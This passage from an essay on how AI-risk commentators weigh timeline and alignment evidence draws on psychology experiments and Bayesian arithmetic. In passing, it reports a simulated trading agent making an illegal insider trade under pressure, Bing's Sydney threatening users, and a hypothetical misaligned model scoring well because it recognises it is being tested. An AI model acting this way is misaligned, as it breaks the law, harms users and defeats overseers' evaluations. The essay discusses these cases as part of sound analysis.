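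The second reply fits poorly with another passage in the FAQ, where Bengio says recent AI has an unexpected ability to capture intuitive understanding. He may have meant that nobody can guarantee such understanding, even if models usually have it. Either way, he considered the specification effect and rejected it.

### The optimists on timelines

In late 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, and *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* quotes them calling this "a tail risk worth considering". One of their arguments was that values are easy to learn. Soares, who had only skimmed the essay, replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that they had confused knowing human values with caring about them. He wrote that nobody had ever disputed that AI would be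 able to work out what humans want.

Pope replied that Soares had misread their claim, which was about the order in which an AI learns things. They argued that human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. If that is right, the date matters little, because alignment comes first however fast AI progresses. Pope had written earlier that year that he expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky expected, "though not necessarily more slowly". He had therefore thought about the speed of progress and had a reason to give it little weight.

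Soares also thinks the order is what matters, but he expects the opposite one. He thinks research into how AI systems work will show developers how to make them much more capable before it shows them how to make them safe. Models' early grasp of norms doesn't establish either order, since Pope's argument also requires that this grasp comes to guide what they do.

Before he left his safety job in December 2025, Adrià Garriga-Alonso explained his optimism in the essay *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* He thinks models learn what is good and bad in pre-training, and that a little further training is enough to make them good. In one test he discusses, a simulated trading agent made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its managers. He thinks the model was trying to please the managers, and points out that instructions strongly discouraging such trades almost eliminated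 them. An explicit prohibition had a similar effect on Mythos 5, though it did not stop every attack.

The biggest objection he could see was that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answered that they are also too weak to hide their plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover. This concerns whether good behaviour will last. The essay does not discuss how an early arrival of AGI would affect the risk. But Transformer quotes him giving a reason to think the date matters less than people suppose: new models are so expensive and improve so gradually that none will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. That argument depends on how many failures they will have time to learn from, which he does not estimate.

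Dalrymple made the largest revision. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had come to think that the most efficient way for an AI to gain strategic ability is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. On this view, the same learning brings powerful AI closer and makes it safer.

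A reader asked whether Dalrymple's idea would mean that leading models are already better than people at moral philosophy. Researchers could test the idea by checking this. The evidence so far doesn't show that they are better, since Kilov and colleagues found that some models did worse than ordinary people on unfamiliar moral cases.

Dalrymple also took time into account, warning that AI is improving faster than governments and society can make it safe, according to The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years*. Someone who read only his new estimate might think he had stopped worrying about speed, and someone who read only the warning might think he had become more pessimistic.

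The 2026 LessWrong essay with the family dog example is harder to classify. Its author divides alignment into four parts: choosing values, loading them into a model, making sure nothing erases them, and making sure they give acceptable results across many situations. He finds the most progress on loading, and warns that anyone who concludes that the whole problem is easy "is mistaken". He doesn't discuss when AGI will arrive. An essay only about whether alignment is tractable wouldn't need to, but the timeline matters for his further claim that the new methods change how people should think about the risk from AI.

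| Observer | Effect stressed | What happened to the other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Timeline | Apparently missed, though he counted manipulation |
| Bengio, June 2023 | Timeline | Considered and rejected |
| Pope and Belrose, 2023 | Specification | Given little weight, because they expect alignment to come before dangerous ability |
| Garriga-Alonso, 2025 | Specification | Mostly left out, though he thinks gradual progress leaves time to correct mistakes |
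| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Specification | Counted, in separate warnings about speed |
| LessWrong essay on tractability, 2026 | Specification | Left out, mostly because it asks a narrower question |

Other observers have counted both effects. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, whose person-year estimates appeared above, cites language models as a reason for increased hope but still predicts that the work will finish too late. Transformer quotes Amodei as writing that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pre-training, which is close to the optimistic reading. He has also put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

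So clear cases of counting only one effect are rarer among these observers than their opposite conclusions suggest. Hinton's is the most likely case, and the evidence for it comes from interviews and a reporter's account of a talk. The six are also not a random sample, because they all explained themselves in public, and people who have to defend a conclusion in writing are more likely to address the obvious objection.

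### Updating on failures but not on successes

Joe Carlsmith has complained about a related mistake. In a December 2025 talk based on his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he recalled Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some users in early 2023. Many people took Sydney as a sign that alignment would be hard. Carlsmith argued that they should then take the lack of further cases like Sydney as a sign that it is easier. He said some people "want to update hard on failures" and learn nothing from successes. Carlsmith was working at Anthropic by then but was speaking only for himself.

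A rule of probability supports him. Before someone sees a result, their current belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(hard) = P(failure) × P(hard, given failure) + P(success) × P(hard, given success)

If a failure would raise someone's confidence that alignment is hard, a success has to lower it, but the two changes need not be the same size. Suppose someone is 50% confident that alignment is hard and thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model will misbehave badly. If bad behaviour would raise their confidence to 70%, good behaviour should lower it only to 45%, because 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50%. A failure can therefore reasonably change their confidence four times as much as a success.

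Small changes add up, however. If this person saw five good models and treated them as independent evidence, their confidence should fall to about 27%. Someone who dismisses each success as minor and never adds them together ends up with the wrong answer, even though each step looks reasonable.

Soares has given the main reason not to add the five successes together. He compared current models to squirrels, which evolution has trained to reproduce and which haven't invented birth control. We can infer almost nothing from this about what cleverer squirrels would do. If present models behave well simply because they are too weak to do otherwise, the same cause explains all five successes, and the fifth adds little to the first. That is a legitimate reply, but anyone who thinks we can learn little about strong models from weak ones needs a separate argument before treating the failures of weak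 models as strong evidence.

### Good reasons to register only one effect

Leaving an effect out of an explanation is not always a mistake, because the other belief may already have been settled. For someone who was 95% sure that AGI would come early, becoming certain would add only 0.75 percentage points to the total in the original four cases. That person can talk about specification alone without being far wrong.

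Other people never held the premise that changed. If Soares is right that he always expected AI to understand human wishes, learning that it does has no specification effect for him to count. The old texts support him on superintelligence but less clearly on systems as weak as GPT-4, so this defence covers only part of the observation.

Bengio's history suggests a subtler way of counting only one effect. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023, he explains why he had not been very worried before. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's book on AI risk and understood its arguments about misalignment, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. That belief had kept him calm, so he changed his mind on news that human-level AI might arrive sooner.

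The four cases show that counting both effects might not have changed his conclusion. Suppose someone like him is considering the risk of catastrophe by 2040 and expects any catastrophe to follow soon after AGI. They start out 5% confident that AGI will come early and 30% confident that specification is easy. If AGI comes early, they put the risk at 40% if specification is hard and 25% if it is easy, so their overall risk by 2040 is about 1.8%. Raising the probability of early AGI to 50% increases that risk to about 18%. If they also become 70% confident that specification is easy, the risk falls to about 15%, which would still alarm them.

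An optimist can have the opposite history. Someone who always expected AGI soon, and feared it because nobody knew how to tell a machine what people want, will mostly notice news about specification. Each kind of person notices the change in whichever belief supported their old view. This may explain much of the apparent one-sidedness without anyone having made an error in reasoning.

The third good reason to count only one effect is that someone asked about only one quantity. A senator who asks when human-level AI will arrive should get an answer about dates. That answer becomes one-sided only when someone treats it as an answer about total risk. Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation. Quoting only half of that answer would make him sound like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on the half.

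### How feelings about a technology shape judged risk

Psychologists have found several ways people reach a single overall verdict too easily. None of the experiments described here tested beliefs about AI, so they can suggest but not confirm explanations for what observers did.

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. People tend to believe that beneficial technologies are also safe, even though useful technologies can be very dangerous and people often accept the danger because of the usefulness. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether a general feeling about a technology produced this belief. They gave students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the technology's benefits or its risks as high or low, and gave no information about the other.

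Students' judgements of the other quality tended to move in the opposite direction. For example, when they read that a technology was very useful, they tended to think it less risky. Changes in judged risk and judged benefit had a correlation of −0.74, with a wide 95% interval from −0.92 to −0.30. In another experiment, time pressure strengthened the link between high benefit and low risk, as one would expect if people rely more on feelings when they have less time to think.

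In 2022 Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with the texts in two much larger studies. They again found a strong negative relationship for all three technologies, but this time telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

A person who talks every day to a considerate assistant may start to feel that AI in general is safe, and could then lower their estimate of dangers that the assistant's good manners don't affect, such as a dictator using obedient AI. Conversely, fear could make someone who has just learned that AGI may be close less willing to see anything helpful in the models' moral knowledge. In both cases, the person has let one effect decide whether they think the other raises or lowers the danger.

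Self-interest can push in either direction too. Bengio wrote that researchers are drawn towards reassuring arguments because it is painful to think their life's work may be destructive. Garriga-Alonso pointed out that people who work on a problem have a reason to make it seem bigger, because their jobs and their sense of importance depend on it. Yet Bengio turned against the direction of his own research, and Garriga-Alonso gave up a job in safety. Self-interest therefore explains these two revisions poorly, though it may still influence other people's.

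### How a verdict changes the evidence for it

In experiments published in 1999, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon studied what happens when people weigh many conflicting considerations. Students judged a software company's lawsuit against an investor who had posted a damaging message about the company on an electronic bulletin board. The company had later gone bankrupt. The case depended on several separate questions, such as whether the message had caused the bankruptcy and whether a bulletin board was more like a newspaper or a telephone network.

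The students had first answered similar questions in unrelated settings, before they knew about the lawsuit, and their answers had little to do with each other. By the time they gave a verdict, their views on nearly every question had shifted to support it. Those who sided with the investor now found the telephone comparison more convincing and also doubted that the message had caused the collapse, though neither point implies the other. The shift began while they were still only leaning towards a verdict, so they were not just inventing reasons afterwards. Simon and colleagues found a similar shift in 2004, when people choosing between two job offers came to care more about whatever favoured their choice.

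Evidence about AI is ambiguous enough for this to happen. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) describes how models' scores on a set of difficult science questions rose from little better than guessing to 90% or more in under three years. Some people conclude that human-level AI is near. Others reply that scientists don't make progress by answering multiple-choice questions. Gleave found both views plausible and asked for new tests that could distinguish between them. Someone who has already reached a verdict will more easily pick the reading that supports it.

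A sign of this process is that the answers to unrelated questions all favour the same conclusion. In Bengio's FAQ, AGI is close, it may not care about human values, and getting it to understand them is hard. In Garriga-Alonso's essay, models are honest, cheating is declining, the misuse of AI "isn't so bad" and data centres are not hard to secure. Either list could be entirely correct. But the arrival date of AGI and the security of data centres have little to do with how well models understand people, so a reader should check each item separately.

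### Two readers who believe the studies they like

In the best-known experiment on the selective use of evidence, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. The researchers varied which method went with which result, and students found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups reported that their views had become more extreme.

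Later research supports the first result better than the second. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues again found that people gave higher ratings to studies they agreed with, but they found more extreme attitudes mainly when people reported how their own views had changed. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three large survey experiments, one on the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence made people's views more extreme. People often rate evidence they dislike as weaker, but they usually still move a little towards it.

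Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that two people's views can rationally move apart if they disagree about some third factor that affects what the evidence means. For example, suppose that an aligned model has only an 80% chance of a perfect score on a safety test, because it sometimes makes honest mistakes. A misaligned model has a 30% chance if it can't tell that it is being tested, and a 95% chance if it can.

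Two people are both 50% confident that the model is aligned, and it gets a perfect score. The first thinks there is only a 10% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the test. For her, the probability of a perfect score from a misaligned model is

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.365

Her confidence in the model rises to 69%. The second thinks that chance is 90%, which makes the probability 0.885, and his confidence falls to 47%. They agree about what each kind of model would do in each situation, and both apply the rules of probability correctly. More test scores of this kind would only widen the gap between their estimates. To agree, they need evidence about whether models recognise tests.

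### What surveys of experts can add

A survey could detect one-sided updating by asking the same people, before and after a surprising result, for their timeline, their view of specification and their estimate of total risk. The published surveys of AI researchers have not done this. The unchanged 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys could mean that respondents counted two effects that cancelled out, or that they counted neither.

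One result from the 2023 survey counts against a very strong affect heuristic among researchers. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. Many researchers evidently expect large benefits while also taking a large danger seriously. The survey doesn't show whether their estimate of the benefits affected their estimate of the danger, or the reverse.

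Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found a sharper division, with views forming two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Holyoak and Simon's work would lead us to expect this pattern, but shared premises could also produce it. Field also found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain power and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts also tended to know least about such arguments. A simpler explanation for some one-sided views is therefore that the people who hold them have never heard the other side.

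### Checks a reader can run

The first check is to write down both effects, with a size for each, before working out the total. Bengio's FAQ contains a formula that makes this easy. It multiplies together the chance that superhuman AI becomes affordable within ten years (*A*), the chance that someone then either gives it a catastrophic goal (*B*) or makes it dangerously misaligned (*C*), and the chance that existing defences fail (1 − *D*):

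*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*)

The timeline effect changes *A*, and the specification effect changes *C*. In an illustrative case where *A* and *B* are 20% and *C* and *D* are 50%, the risk is 6%. Raising *A* to 50% makes the risk 15%, halving *C* to 25% instead makes it 4%, and doing both makes it 10%. Hinton's worry about manipulation belongs in *D*, since an AI that understands people can talk its way past some defences. Lowering *D* to 40% after both changes raises the risk from 10% to 12%. Filling in every line keeps a reader from leaving out an effect by accident, though the guesses can still be bad.

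A list of effects should include a rough size for each one. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported a drop in its author's estimated probability of doom from 5% to 1%. A commenter objected that the post's lists of changing risks did not explain the new total. Someone who can't say roughly how much each item contributed probably chose the total first.

The second check is to ask what the opposite observation would have shown, as Mowshowitz did in the dispute over MIRI's predictions. Here, anyone who would have raised their estimate of the total risk on learning that fluent models could not tell kindness from cruelty has to lower it at least slightly on learning that they can.

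The same check works for timelines. In the earlier illustration, a fluent model has a 95% chance of grasping norms if AGI is near and a 90% chance if it is far off. A person who already knows that models are fluent, and is 50% confident that AGI is near, should go up to 51% on learning that they grasp norms. If the models had failed to grasp norms, that person should have dropped to 33%. The fact that failure would have justified a large change in confidence therefore doesn't justify an equally large change now.

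The last check is whether each revision began before or after the verdict. Dated notes are a better guide to this than memory, because the students in the lawsuit experiments changed their views while they were still making up their minds. Bengio's writings are close to a dated record. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed by how well it worked, and his concern grew over the winter and spring until he signed an open letter calling for caution. He seems to have revised his timeline before he became alarmed, which is a good sign. He published his answer to the argument that AI will understand human values in June 2023, after signing the letter, so it is the part of his reasoning to check most carefully, though he wrote in the same document that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".
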